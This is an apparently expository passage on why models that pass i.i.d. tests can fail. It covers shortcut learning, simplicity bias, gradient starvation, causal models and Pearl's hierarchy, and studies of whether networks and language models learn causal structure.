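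The model had used the noise to memorise the hundred or so exceptions. Noise vectors with many coordinates are nearly unrelated to one another, so weights fitted to the noise in the exceptions correct those examples and barely affect the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that, for a large enough shortcut and enough noise features, combining the shortcut with memorised noise needs smaller weights than any solution that relies mainly on the reliable feature. The model settles on this combination because gradient descent on the log loss tends towards the widest margin. They also prove that, in the same setting, a linear model with equal margins on all examples would use the reliable feature alone. Excess capacity can't be the cause, since the model had fewer parameters than examples, and neither can the aim of minimising risk, since the rule with the lowest true risk uses only the reliable feature.

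### Simplicity bias

The two features in the derivation are equally simple. In practice, an intended feature such as an animal's shape is usually more complicated than a shortcut such as the colour of the grass. Neural networks tend to fit simple features first, a tendency called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the idea precise enough to test. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature alone. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

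In their best-known experiment, the researchers stacked two small pictures into one image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST on top and a car or truck from CIFAR-10 below. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They trained four standard architectures on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. Swapping the vehicles changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence, but swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. Yet one of these architectures, when trained on the vehicles alone, classified 95.4% of them correctly.

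The vehicles are therefore slightly less predictive in practice than the digits, which might account for part of the result. Shah and colleagues ruled out this explanation on artificial data. They combined one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy with many seven-band features, each able to give 100%. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% on the i.i.d. test. Networks trained with it used only that feature and reached about 94% to 95%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help.

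It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously and establish it, but only for networks with one hidden layer. There is also some doubt about what a network has learned when a feature doesn't affect its output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the digits and vehicles, treating the top ranks of the network's spectrum as its most important features, and reports that networks do generally learn about the vehicles. If so, a network may contain information about the vehicles that has no effect on its answers.

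### Gradient starvation

A network can stop at the first feature that works because learning that feature shrinks all later updates. In the derivation, the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) scales every update. It fell from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 after one step, about 75 times smaller. By then the large feature is enough to classify the data, and the small feature almost stops growing because its updates are scaled by the same factor. This effect is called gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined for frequent features slowing down the learning of rare ones.

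Pezeshki and colleagues turned it into a definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* the trained model's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if making one feature stronger reduces the final response to the other. The two-feature model behaves this way. At a margin of 5, the small feature contributes 5/(1 + k²), which is 2.5 when the features are equally large and 0.5 when k = 3. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs for two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks, which they approximate as linear in their parameters. Animals show something similar, as Geirhos and colleagues note: once a flash of light predicts food, an animal sometimes fails to learn a new cue that predicts it equally well.

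Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the idea by training networks to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images showed blond men. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 40.4% in the worst group. The team then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that its gradients vanish. Average accuracy fell to 91.6%, while accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.2%.

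So the training images contained enough information to classify the rare group, but ordinary training had not used it. It is less certain that gradient starvation was the reason. The team tuned the penalty's four settings separately for this task, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

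### Predictive features and available features

Strength in this sense combines how reliably a feature predicts the label with how easily a network can extract it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the first property predictivity and the second availability. They generated data with a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more predictive, then amplified the shortcut. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1.

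With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was the less accurate feature. One such network scored 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of it, and networks with non-linear units showed more.

The size of a feature affects which rule a linear model learns when many sets of weights fit the data equally well. This was the case in the two-feature derivation, where the path of gradient descent determined which of infinitely many equally good solutions the model reached, and the model favoured the large feature by a factor of k². Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models because they used noisy features, which make the classes overlap and give logistic regression a single best set of weights. Amplifying a feature then changes how quickly training finds the best rule, but not what that rule is.

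Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased and that networks with ReLU units, a common non-linear kind, are biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. They measure bias by how rescaling a feature changes the pattern of predictions, apart from its overall scale. Linear networks are unbiased on this measure even though, in their formula, the prediction weights each feature by the square of its amplification, as in the derivation. The result for ReLU networks relies on an approximation, and the bias first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

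Availability matters in photographs too. Using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background gradually more predictive. Accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background dropped far more than it would for an ideal classifier. It partly recovered when the researchers cut away patches of the background or removed the background's colour, leaving the bird unchanged.

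In these experiments a larger area made a feature more available, but a shortcut can be as small as one pixel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 15.6% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training. They chose pixels whose new colour differed strongly and consistently from the originals, so contrast and consistency can make up for small size. A network trained on the unaltered images classified 99.5% of the altered training images correctly. The intended solution therefore fit the altered images almost as well as the shortcut did, but training on those images did not find it.

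### Hospitals and overlapping words

In the best-known medical case, *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), networks were trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the others, so sorting the images by hospital was enough to predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. The AUC, the usual score for such a model, is the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

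The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Networks could also identify the source of more than 99.9% of images from the first two. According to Geirhos and colleagues, one clue was a metal token on the scans that differs between hospitals. To test whether the unequal disease rates mattered, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that the rates at the two institutions were either equal or ten times apart. The tenfold gap raised the score on images from those institutions but not on images from Indiana.

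This network had learned something about pneumonia, because it scored 0.815 in an unfamiliar hospital, far above the 0.5 of random ranking. The hospital signal made it look better than it was. Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they describe it as predicting well without learning much about pneumonia at all.

The other standard case is HANS, one of the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues used for language models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judged a second sentence to follow from a first whenever it reused the first one's words, and they built the test around three such heuristics:

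| Heuristic | What the second sentence reuses | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | words, in any order | The judge thanked the lawyer. | The lawyer thanked the judge. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words | The nurse near the driver slept. | The driver slept. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit | If the train stopped, the guard slept. | The train stopped. |

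In the training set, MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in which lexical overlap led to the right answer and only 261 in which it led to the wrong one. BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS pairs for which the heuristics give the wrong answer, it mostly did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Adding similar pairs to the training data greatly improved its accuracy, so the architecture could represent a better rule.

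### Would networks generalise without simplicity bias?

Large networks can fit random labels, so they could fit any training set in countless ways that would fail on new examples. Many researchers think networks generalise because gradient descent favours simple functions. If so, removing this bias to get rid of shortcuts might do more harm than good. Pezeshki and colleagues accept part of this argument, conjecturing that starvation protects the network from overfitting to weaker features when training and test data share the same dominant feature. In the two-feature model, the weights (0.5, 1.5) are a good result if the designers wanted the network to use the large feature, because reversing the small feature still leaves a margin of 4.

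Recent theory suggests when the bias helps and when it hurts. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner has to store a rule and then whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels, and it prefers the rule with the smallest total:

total length = bits for the rule + bits for the labels, given the rule.

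Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of examples, so that encoding the labels takes a further 0.47 bits each. The intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. For n examples the totals are 100 + 0.47n and 1,000 bits. The shortcut's total is smaller up to about 1,900 examples and the intended rule's is smaller beyond that, so more data removes this shortcut. But if the shortcut is never wrong in training, as with the stars and moons, its total stays at 100 bits however many examples there are.

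More data can also do harm. A complex but unreliable cue, such as a combination of traces left by one hospital's equipment, may take more bits to store than it saves on a small dataset, but become worth storing as the dataset grows. Kasetty and colleagues therefore predict that limiting the data sometimes prevents a model from learning such cues. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor. This gives the theory some support, but one benchmark cannot show how often more data helps or harms on natural datasets.

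The objection is therefore a good reason not to remove simplicity bias altogether, but it does not show that the existing bias is the best one. In Shah's artificial data, the bias lowered accuracy by five points even on the i.i.d. test. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) makes a similar claim in its title. The architecture also helps determine which rules are simple, as the position rule showed, so an engineer can change which rules those are and still keep a preference for simple ones.

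### A shortcut according to whom?

The other objection is that "shortcut" describes a network's failure to do what people expected, rather than a property of the network itself. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that in medicine, people may want a model to depart from human judgement to improve on it.

Nagarajan and colleagues define spurious features without referring to intentions. Given a family of distributions on which the model has to work, they call a feature invariant if the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across the family uses it, and spurious otherwise. Once the family is fixed, whether a feature is spurious is a mathematical question whose answer does not depend on anyone's intentions.

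The designers still have to choose the family, however, because the training data do not determine which one is right. If the pneumonia model only read X-rays from the two institutions that supplied its training data, and their disease rates stayed the same, the hospital an X-ray came from would be legitimate evidence. A doctor similarly considers how common a disease is among her patients. The same feature becomes spurious when the family includes Indiana, or a year in which Mount Sinai admits fewer patients with pneumonia. The designers express their choice through the data they select, the architecture or the tests.

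## Can a model trained on observations learn what causes what?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the family of distributions on which a model has to work. When people act on a model's predictions, the distributions produced by their interventions matter too. A hospital that starts giving a drug to every patient, or a shop that doubles its prices, creates data unlike what it collected before. Predicting the result of such a change requires information about what causes what, which past observations may not contain.

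### Two mechanisms with the same data

The usual way to write down such information is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM by four components: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a probability distribution over them; the variables that the model explains; and, for each of these, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables. Drawing the background values from their distribution and evaluating the functions, causes before effects, produces one observation. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

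An example with two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, shows why this matters. In model A, X is a fair coin toss and Y copies X correctly 90% of the time. Model B reverses the roles, so Y is the fair coin toss and X copies Y with the same accuracy.

| Quantity | Model A: X causes Y | Model B: Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
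| P(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(Y = 1 given that X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Models A and B have the same joint distribution, so no one can tell them apart from observations alone, however many there are. Setting X to 1 in model A makes Y equal to 1 nine times out of ten, because Y still copies X. Setting X to 1 in model B stops X from copying Y but doesn't affect Y, which still equals 1 half the time.

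Any rule for predicting Y from X also has the same risk in model A as in model B. ERM returns the rule "Y equals X", which is wrong 10% of the time. If someone then sets X by tossing a separate coin, the rule is still wrong 10% of the time in model A, but 50% of the time in model B.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives everyday examples of each. An example of seeing is what a symptom tells us about a disease. An example of doing is whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. An example of imagining is whether a headache went away because of the aspirin. Questions of this last kind are counterfactuals, because they concern what would have happened if something had been different.

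In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, observed survival rates favour a drug that would lower survival if everyone took it. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant people usually have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

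| Survival rate | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: among patients who happened to be treated or untreated | 74% | 32% |
| Doing: if doctors treated everyone or no one | 25% | 40% |

Giving the drug to everyone would lower survival by 15 percentage points, but it looks helpful in the records because 74% of the patients who took it were resistant.

We can also ask a counterfactual question about the same population, such as whether the drug would have saved a patient who went untreated and died. To answer this, we keep only the background conditions that fit those facts, replace the function for treatment so that the patient receives the drug, and work out survival again. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3% of the population. Those who were resistant, and whom the drug would therefore have saved, make up 1.05% of the population, so the probability that the drug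 would have saved an untreated patient who died is about 2%.

Even a controlled experiment doesn't generally settle counterfactual questions. Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that nobody can repeat a drug trial on the same people without the drug. Suppose a hidden fair coin lands on 0 or 1. In one model, Y equals the coin whatever X is. In another, Y equals the coin when X = 0 and its opposite when X = 1. An experimenter who sets X to either value will find Y = 1 half the time in both models. But for a person with X = 0 and Y = 0, setting X to 1 would have left Y at 0 in the first model and changed it to 1 in the second. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) identifies an exception, which is that experiments do determine the counterfactuals in a finite model where nothing is random.

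### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such examples are the rule. A higher layer collapses to a lower one, for a given SCM, if every SCM that matches the given one on the lower layer also matches it on the higher layer. Their causal hierarchy theorem, restated in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), is that the SCMs for which this happens have measure zero. An SCM picked at random would have probability zero of being one of them, just as a random point in a square has probability zero of falling on a particular line. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* strengthens the result for the step from seeing to doing by showing that the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones. More data and computing power therefore don't help a learner whose data and assumptions all belong to the first layer.

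The theorem covers SCMs with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops. It also concerns what data determine without any further assumptions. With some knowledge of the causal structure, observations often suffice. In the medical example, suppose a researcher knows that doctors decide on the drug only by blood pressure and chance. All treated patients with high blood pressure survived, compared with 1.6% of treated patients without it. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so

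P(survival given do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25,

which is the correct answer, calculated from records alone. A network trained by ERM could have estimated each of these rates. The researcher's assumption about the doctors justifies combining them in this way, and the records can't confirm that assumption.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error of a learner that makes no such assumptions. If two candidate models fit all the observations but give different answers to a share d of the possible interventions, any model the learner returns must differ from at least one of them on a share of at least d/2, and that one may be the true model. The bound does not shrink as the dataset grows, provided the candidates differ only in situations that never arise without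 an intervention.

The team tested this with images of three handwritten digits whose ink colour was correlated with the digit. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits, the same rate as labels based only on colour. This intervention exposed the same kind of ambiguity that D'Amour's near-optimal sets contain.

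### Finding the variables as well as the arrows

A structural causal model (SCM) starts from a list of variables, but a camera records only pixels, and a single pixel has little causal effect on anything. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines causal representation learning as the task of discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. A model that found these variables could reuse the mechanisms between them in new situations.

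Schölkopf and colleagues base their programme on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which states that the process producing each variable from its causes is a separate module. Changing one module does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. A consequence is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which states that when a distribution changes, usually only a few mechanisms have changed. An example of a change in distribution is a rise in the chance that X = 1 in model A from 0.5 to 0.8.

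| Description | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | P(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | P(Y = 1 given X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effect to cause | P(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| | P(X = 1 given Y = 1) | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| | P(X = 1 given Y = 0) | 0.1 | 0.31 |

Both halves of the table describe the same data, but the change alters only one number in the causal direction and all three in the other. A learner that stores the causal description has to re-estimate only that number, so it should adapt from fewer examples. Data from before and after the change can also be used to guess the direction of causation, which is why several training methods use data from more than one environment. The guess is reliable only if the hypothesis holds, and a new hospital may differ from the old one in its patients, equipment and staff all at once.

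When the variables themselves are hidden, i.i.d. data fail to identify even what they are. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for independent hidden factors. A simple case uses two such factors, say the size and the brightness of a shape, each measured on a scale where it follows a standard normal distribution. Call them Z₁ and Z₂, and define

W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2.

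These mixtures are also independent and standard normal, and they too fully determine the image. A model that encodes W₁ and W₂ can therefore fit the distribution of images exactly as well as one that encodes size and brightness. But changing only the size changes both W₁ and W₂. The proof covers factors with other distributions by using non-linear mixtures. A network may still learn the separate factors if it has an inductive bias that favours them.

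Data from interventions do not necessarily solve this problem. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that predicts a target Y from observations in many environments. In each environment, an intervention has set the hidden causes of Y to different values. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error across all environments is unique, and it uses the true mechanism that produces Y. It consists of an encoder, which turns the observations into hidden variables, and a function that turns those variables into a prediction. The function can undo any invertible scrambling of the encoder's output, so the predictions stay the same while the hidden variables become meaningless. Requiring the function to be linear still leaves most of the scrambling unconstrained. A model can therefore predict Y reliably under all these interventions and have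 no internal parts that correspond to the causes of Y.

### Does robust behaviour require a causal model?

Bing's result seems to conflict with a theorem from Google DeepMind. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to maximise some utility, including a classifier choosing a label. The paper measures an agent's performance by regret, the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable in the same circumstances.

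Their premises are fairly strong. The relevant variables are given and have finitely many values, and the agent's decision does not affect them. The best policy must differ between at least some environments. The agent must also have low regret after every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that does not depend on the other variables, for instance by fixing, shifting or flipping it. The agent knows which intervention or mixture has been applied.

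The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the two-variable example, suppose an agent must bet on Y without seeing X or Y. It is told that with probability q someone will set X to 1, and that otherwise someone will set Y to 0. If p is P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)), then Y will be 1 with probability qp, so an optimal agent bets on 1 only if qp is above one half. In model A, where p = 0.9, its bet switches when q passes 0.56. In model B, where p = 0.5, it never has a reason to switch. Anyone who varies q and sees where the bet switches can calculate the effect of the intervention as p = 0.5/q, using the value of q at the switch, even though both models would have produced the same observations.

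Repeating this with other mixtures reveals the causal graph and all its probabilities, at least for the variables that influence the utility. The theorem holds for almost all environments, since a finely tuned one might contain a variable that never changes which decision is best. If the agent has a small regret δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

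The results of Bing and colleagues and of Richens and Everitt are compatible because their premises differ. In Bing and colleagues' environments, nobody intervenes on Y, so a single predictor is best everywhere and never has to adapt. Richens and Everitt require the agent to change its decisions correctly from one environment to the next.

Their theorem shows that the agent's policies together contain the information in a causal model. An agent that meets the premises must therefore predict the effects of interventions, but it need not have internal parts that correspond to variables and mechanisms, even though the phrase "learned a causal model" suggests that it does. For example, a giant table listing the right decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, although no entry in the table corresponds to a variable or a mechanism.

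The theorem also does not imply that trained networks meet its premises. Richens and Everitt note that an agent with enough data to learn the joint distribution P(X, Y) may still face a causal discovery problem before it can adapt, because the direction of causation generally cannot be identified from that distribution. To achieve low regret across all these shifts, a model trained by ERM on observational data therefore needs assumptions or an inductive bias that happens to favour the true causal structure.

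### Agents that pursue longer goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. The agent receives a goal and acts on it, and a goal may consist of up to n sub-goals that it must achieve in order. Its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent for every such goal. Then its choices determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

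√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P = 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the bound is 0.1 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the bound is 0.1 for goals with 501 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models in their experiments even from agents that strongly violated the assumptions.

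The proof again relies on choices between two options. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot must push the door 50 times, and it can achieve its goal either by having the door open at most k times or by having it open more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these options. A competent robot picks "more than k" when k is below 35 and "at most k" when k is 35 or higher, so we can recover the 70% by dividing the value of k where it switches by 50.

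The argument does not hold for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing useful about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal for such goals but incompetent at longer ones. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, so it would choose the same one whether the two actions succeeded 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. An ordinary classifier also makes a single decision, but the 2024 theorem can still apply to it, because that theorem depends on how an agent performs when its environment changes, rather than when its goals get longer.

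*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens several of the premises. It replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret over a set of test goals, and it allows agents that choose partly at random. Under one choice of the free constant in its bound, an average regret of 2% adds three percentage points to the average error of the recovered model. The paper also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that their memory must distinguish any histories that call for clearly different predictions in the tests. According to Nayebi, other 2026 extensions still assume that the agent can observe the whole environment or its goals.

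Nayebi adds that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered probabilities describe the effects of interventions but generally don't determine counterfactuals. They may also not show how two features of the same state affect each other. He also notes that even a very capable agent need not distinguish situations that it never has to tell apart to achieve its goals.

### Good predictions of orbits without the law of gravity

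Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Newton's laws can also be used to work out what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that makes predictions like Kepler's also learns Newton's laws, the mechanism behind its data. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999.

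Vafa and colleagues then used a test they call an inductive bias probe to examine how the network generalised from a little new information. Under Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies form a state that determines their later motion. The researchers created 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with a simple function of this state, and fine-tuned the network on each. If the network had organised what it learned around the Newtonian state, it should have given similar outputs for orbits in similar states. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

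They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. An automatic search for a formula that fit them returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. The same search found the correct law in the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state.

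This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because the comparison model received the masses directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions probably contain little information about it. That hardly explains why the distance is missing, since it can be calculated from the positions. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. Accurate prediction is therefore compatible with learning the right law, but training an ordinary transformer to predict the next position did not favour that law.

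Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such training favours instead. Two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from the earlier ones. About 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on random yes-or-no labels for boards. They scored how consistently each network gave the same output for move lists that lead to the same board, and different outputs for lists that lead to different boards, with 1 as a perfect score on each measure. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for identical boards, about the same as an untrained network, and 0.62 for different boards, down from 0.84 without pretraining.

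The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the team fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The networks had kept the distinctions that reduce next-token loss and blurred others. Earlier researchers had shown that a simple classifier can often read the board from an Othello network's internal activity. This is compatible with the probe's results, because a network can contain information that it does not use when it learns a new task. Networks that did better on the probe also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player had more tiles.

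### Causal questions put to language models

Language models can answer many causal questions, and researchers have tried to find out whether they calculate the answers. The most common test is CLADDER, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It generates yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's layers. Each question describes a causal graph in everyday language, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Because the program can always generate new questions, memorising old ones should not help. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

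Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the generator leaves shortcuts in its questions. Many questions about a treatment's effect give the probability of the outcome first without the treatment, then with it. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. This comparison is the correct calculation in a graph without common causes, but the shortcut also works on questions that supply up to seven probabilities. A random forest, a simple classifier built from decision trees, scored 87% using only surface features of the text. Four open-weight language models that had probably never seen the test scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 of its questions.

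The team then deleted parts of the questions and put them to five leading models:

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both | accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| Removing some or all of the probabilities, so that nobody can calculate the answer | accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance |
| Switching to CounterBench, a similar test from another team | leading models scored 48.6% to 52.2%, about the level of guessing |

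Small changes of wording could matter more than these deletions. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it answer wrongly nearly every time.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLADDER questions in training and learned the generator's patterns. Their experiments are good evidence that a high CLADDER score does not establish causal reasoning. Their explanation is less certain, because the training data are secret and some results have other possible explanations. For instance, a model might use its knowledge of the world to infer a missing graph from the variables' names. Jin and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy when they replaced these names with nonsense words, though the replacement leaves the numerical patterns intact. CounterBench doesn't isolate causal reasoning either, since the random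 forest trained on CLADDER's surface features scored 79.1% on it. The leading models evidently did not use the same features on CounterBench, and their scores alone don't show whether they failed at causal reasoning or at something else about the questions.

Results from other tests are more mixed. In 2024, Pacchiardi and colleagues analysed many benchmarks and ranked CLADDER among those least open to surface shortcuts. In a 2025 study cited by Clarke and colleagues, Jacqueline Maasch and others built longer causal problems from simpler ones. Every model tested except o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did worse as the problems became more complex.

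### Text that records experiments

The hierarchy theorem does not settle the matter for language models, because although they learn by passively reading, some of the text they read is about interventions. Drug trials, bug reports and accounts of recipes that went wrong describe what happened after somebody changed something.

Suppose that in half of the records in the two-variable example, someone set X by tossing a separate coin, and that those records are labelled. Among the records where someone set X to 1, Y equals 1 in 90% of cases in model A and in 50% in model B. The two models now produce different data, and ERM will learn the right effect from either, just as it learns any other conditional probability. The obstacle is therefore the information missing from purely observational data. ERM can learn the effects of interventions that the data record, but it has no guarantee for interventions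 that nobody has tried or written about.

Matej Zečević and colleagues accept that text contains causal facts, but they argue in a 2023 paper that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements because their training text contains them. In their view, a model can answer that altitude affects temperature by learning patterns in sentences about altitude and temperature, without representing the mechanism. This would explain why models do well on familiar causal facts, and it fits Clarke's results. Correct answers about familiar subjects therefore can't show whether a model has learned what causes what. A decisive test must use causal relations that the training data do not contain.

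In tests of this kind in 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation, on recordings of an expert that first experimented to find out which variables affected which and then used the results to reach a goal. In new situations the agents ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never occurred in their training data. In a more complex environment, adding written explanations to the recordings helped the agents generalise, even when two features had always occurred together in training. A language model trained only to predict text could also experiment and then use the results when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

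These agents had learned a procedure for discovering causal facts, rather than new causal facts from passive data. This doesn't conflict with the hierarchy theorem, because the agent's own experiments supply the interventional data. The procedure needs an environment in which the agent can act, so it can't help a model that has to answer from observations alone.

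## Are these three problems or one?

A model can pass its i.i.d. test and then fail because of underspecification, a shortcut or missing causal information. These three problems often occur together, but each can occur without the others, so one remedy might not fix them all.

### Failing alike and failing differently

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model with a good i.i.d. score can fail in use. In a structural failure, the rule with the lowest i.i.d. risk is wrong for deployment, typically because a spurious feature predicts the label in the training distribution. In an underspecified failure, at least one model with near-optimal i.i.d. risk would work well in deployment, but nothing in the pipeline selects it. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, add that behaviour can still vary between training runs after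 engineers have dealt with poorly curated data and mismatched objectives.

Structural failures tend to look the same in every copy of a model. Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of a positive label by six in the training data, whatever the other features are. In logistic regression, the best weight for this cue is ln 6, or about 1.8, and every run that trains for long enough ends near that value. All the copies then rely equally on the cue and make the same mistakes when it stops predicting the label.

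Suppose two features of equal size both match the label on every training example. The loss depends only on the sum of their weights, and gradient descent adds the same amount to each, so any initial difference between the weights remains after training.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Margin in training | Margin with the second feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (3.5, 1.5) | 5 | 2 |
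| (−1, 1) | (1.5, 3.5) | 5 | −2 |

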